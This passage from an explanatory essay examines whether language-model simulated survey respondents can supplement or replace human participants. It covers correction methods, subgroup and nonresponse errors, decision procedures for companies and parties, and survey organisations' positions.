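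The corrected estimates were mostly the average of the 100 human answers, with a small adjustment. The weights chosen for the simulated answers averaged about 0.15 for the food survey, 0.3 for the question on living standards and 0.05 for the one on the Supreme Court. The largest gain in precision was 14 percent, equivalent to 14 extra interviews. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the simulated answers full weight, precision fell by about a third or more on average.

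Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* whether twins could make up for missing participants in experiments. They compared people's answers in 12 experiments with those of the twins that Toubia and colleagues had released with their dataset. Twins can make the estimate of a treatment effect more precise only if they predict which people will answer higher or lower than others in the same group. The correlation between twins' and people's answers within groups was typically 0.03, and the highest was 0.26.

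In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, reasonably close to the human effect of 0.76. But the correlation was only 0.003, so the twins would have saved almost no interviews. In another experiment, the twins' effect was in the wrong direction, yet the correlation was 0.26.

The researchers then considered a hypothetical study that had recruited only 90 percent of its planned participants. Even with unlimited simulated answers, making up for the missing 10 percent would require a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) between the simulated and human answers. None of the 12 experiments had a correlation that high.

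Those twins came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and many of the experiments had little to do with the information in people's profiles. The researchers therefore tried six models, including GPT-5.4, on a study of how Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, where a person's party is clearly relevant. The best model's average correlation was 0.22. The largest potential reduction in variance was 6.9 percent, which would make estimates from 500 interviews about as precise as estimates from 537.

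Better models should increase these savings, but probably only up to a limit, because people change their answers from one week to the next and no simulation can predict random changes. The savings also matter more in some fields than others. A health agency running a very expensive trial might welcome a 10 percent gain, while a student with an online questionnaire could get the same gain by recruiting a few more people, without having to explain the statistics.

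Training a model on the human answers may save more. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a method that teaches a model how answers shift between subgroups and reduces the real data needed by 53 to 69 percent. This is a saving in training data, so it isn't comparable with the gains in precision above. Researchers also can't use the same human answers for both training and correction, because a model looks more accurate on people it was trained on, which would make the correction too small. With 1,000 human answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

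### When does the correction hold?

The people interviewed must come from the same population as the people simulated, or the researchers must be able to weight them to match. If the bus company interviews only morning commuters, it learns how wrong the simulation is about commuters, but the error may be quite different for pensioners who travel at midday.

Carrying a correction from one population to another is therefore risky. Wang, Hunt and colleagues took corrections from up to 500 participants in the study of Democrats and Republicans and applied them to simulated answers for a different panel. On average, the corrected estimates came within 7 points of the original study's results for five of the six models, but remained about 29 points away for Llama 4 Scout. No one had asked the second panel these questions, so the right answer is unknown, but the six sets of estimates differ too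 much to all be right.

A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a small group worse. Suppose that 25 of the 500 passengers interviewed use wheelchairs, and that their support for the timetable is 40 percent in the simulation but 60 percent in reality. Subtracting the overall error of 9 points lowers the estimate to 31 percent, which is off by 29 points instead of 20. The estimate for all passengers would still be accurate.

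In the food survey, correcting everyone's answers by the same amount reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but increased it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Women were half the sample, so a uniform correction can increase the error even for a group that isn't a minority.

The company could calculate a separate correction for wheelchair users, but it has interviewed only 25 of them, which gives a margin of sampling error of about 20 percentage points. Even a correlation of 0.8 between simulated and human answers within this group would reduce the margin to about 12 points. To get an accurate figure, the company would need to interview many more wheelchair users.

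The method also doesn't correct for people who refuse to be interviewed. If passengers who dislike the company ignore its invitations, the human answers are too favourable, and correcting the simulation against them reproduces that bias. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, tested a related correction on artificial data in which people's willingness to respond depended on their answers. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value at most 0.2 percent of the time. Ordinary polls, with response rates near 1 percent, face this problem too.

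Replacing human data with simulated answers requires stronger assumptions than combining the two. The model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate. When researchers analysed these as if they were human labels, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time, because the errors were concentrated where they distorted the relation being measured.

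### Deciding whether to trust, correct or abandon a simulation

Tigre and Souto offer companies a procedure with three possible outcomes, "Trust", "Correct" and "Walk Away". It distinguishes between simulating the wrong mix of customers and simulating the right customers but getting their answers wrong; reweighting can fix only the first problem.

The company starts with the cheap checks, comparing the simulated customers' profiles with its own records and then running the same panel on several models. It should stop if the models disagree about which customers are keenest. Even if they agree, it still has to survey real customers, because models can make the same error.

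In the paper's invented example, a company that wants to sell a biodegradable cleaning product surveys 200 customers. For each segment, it calculates how much real interest rises when simulated interest rises by one point. The result is 1.12 for urban women aged 25 to 34, so the company trusts the simulation for them. It is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, whose simulated answers need correction, and 0.48 for rural women over 55, for whom the company should rely on the survey alone. Correction requires a record of everyone the company invited, including those who didn't reply. Firms that buy answers from an outside panel usually have no such record.

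Deciding segment by segment is sensible, but the thresholds are only rules of thumb. Splitting 200 customers into segments leaves too few in each to distinguish a score of 0.48 from the cut-off of 0.5. The measure also can't detect a constant error. If every simulated customer's interest were 20 points too high, the score would still be a perfect 1, so a company forecasting sales should also compare the simulated and human averages.

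A simulation can also be good enough for one purpose and not for another, as D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found. In their European data, several models ranked age and education groups roughly correctly by their general attitudes to AI, but did worse on specific uses of AI at work. Those models might have helped a campaign decide which age group to address first, but they would not have helped an employer planning to monitor staff with AI.

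Political parties often use focus groups to hear how people argue with each other. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose that before simulating one, parties consider its purpose, the harm a wrong result could do and how much real data the simulation contains. They recommend always using human participants to learn how voters form political views together. A simulation may be enough to compare slogans for an internal discussion. Riskier decisions require simulations with more real data, and when the stakes are highest, the party should also test its choice on people before acting on it. In Karpas's podcast, Novelli gives the example of deciding whether to enter an alliance, which no party should base on simulated voters.

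This guidance is based on reasoning about known faults, and no one has shown that parties that follow it make better decisions. It does identify a danger that accuracy tests don't detect. Party factions already leak the focus group results that suit them, and a faction could cheaply rerun a simulation until it got the result it wanted. Requiring parties to record every run would help more than improving the model.

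Another approach uses simulation to decide where to spend the interviewing budget. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a model's accuracy varied predictably between questions and demographic groups, so pollsters could rely on it more where it is likely to be accurate and interview people for the rest. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, suggests interviewing more of the people about whom the model is least confident. Both plans depend on being able to tell when the model is wrong, and Gligorić's would assign few interviews to people whom the model stereotypes with high confidence.

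### Uses that don't represent anyone

Some uses of simulated respondents need no correction because the answers never appear in the results. For example, a researcher can run a thousand simulated respondents through a questionnaire to check that those who say they have no children aren't asked about their children's school. This test can reveal a fault in the software even if the simulated respondents are unrealistic.

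Gligorić, who also worked on the study by Krsteski and colleagues, gives the example of comparing "How often do you eat fruit?" with "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?" to see whether the simulated answers suggest that one wording is ambiguous. Researchers could also try out invitations or estimate how large a payment would persuade people to take part. These last two uses involve claims about people, since an invitation that works on simulated pensioners may not work on real ones. But the mistake would show up in the response rate, and the researcher could then change the invitation.

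In *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*, Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024) considered whether models could speed up the design of open-ended questions, which researchers otherwise have to test on people. Their title is a warning against treating simulated answers as a preview of real ones. A simulated respondent can still help find a badly worded question, but if it finds no problem, that is weak evidence that the question is clear.

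Using simulation to choose which ideas to test on people is risky. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 work. At those rates, about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones would pass the simulation. Fewer than one in ten of the ideas that passed would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

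These are the highest rates in the study, and some of the effects not found in people may be real but small. Ranking ideas by the size of their simulated effects should also work better than accepting every idea with a significant effect, because GPT-4 distinguished large effects from small ones well in the *Nature* study.

### What survey organisations recommend

Survey organisations mostly accept simulated answers as a supplement to human data but not as a replacement. Pew Research Center does not use any simulated answers in its polls. Verian, a commercial research agency, says that in social research a synthetic sample "cannot replace the richness and legitimacy of real human responses".

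NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*, but is also studying how to combine simulated and human answers. The programme of the statistics conference JSM (2026) lists a talk that Leah Christian of NORC co-wrote on integrating synthetic respondents with human panels. All three organisations have a stake in human surveys, but their recommendations fit the evidence, because the combined studies saved few interviews and still needed people for the correction.

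Readers also need to know which kind of data they are looking at. According to Silver Bulletin, the news site Axios reported in March 2026 that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were language models. A label such as "AI-assisted" would not be enough, because it also covers research in which real people give the answers. In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), for example, an AI interviewer called Charlotte phones a real person and asks for his views. Anyone who publishes a figure should at least state how many people answered, how many answers were simulated and whether the researchers corrected one set against the other.

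### Who writes the questions?

Prediction-powered inference corrects the answers but doesn't change the questions. If the bus company's list of reasons for not taking the bus omits bus drivers not stopping, the corrected results will omit that reason too.

Under Harding's strong objectivity, the company would involve wheelchair users earlier, to help write the questions and decide which groups need a separate correction. The choice of groups determines for which groups the company will notice errors. The increase in error for women in the food survey was visible only because the researchers had calculated the results by sex. After the survey, the same wheelchair users could help interpret the answers.

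The company has to interview 500 people for the correction anyway, so it could also ask them all an open question about what the survey has missed. This would cost little, but it would be useful only if someone reads the replies and has the authority to change the questionnaire.

AI researchers have tried something similar. For *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups with 56 disabled people. The participants asked a chatbot their own questions about disability, then discussed and labelled its answers. They rarely found the answers blatantly offensive, but they described subtler stereotypes they knew from their own lives and the media, such as presenting disabled people as an inspiration or as needing rescue by people without disabilities.

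A conventional test in which raters judged whether each answer was toxic would have missed most of this, and so would a proxy that predicted those raters' verdicts perfectly. The participants could say what was wrong in their own terms. They also suggested training the model on material that portrays disability positively and includes a wider range of disabled people.

The researchers still chose the topic and ran the sessions, and participants gained no power to make a developer change its model. The 19 conversations also cannot show how often these stereotypes occur in ordinary use. To measure this, a developer could ask disabled raters to label a random sample of a chatbot's answers for the stereotypes the groups had described. A rater proxy could then label many thousands more, and the developer could use the human labels to correct the proxy's estimate of how common each stereotype is.
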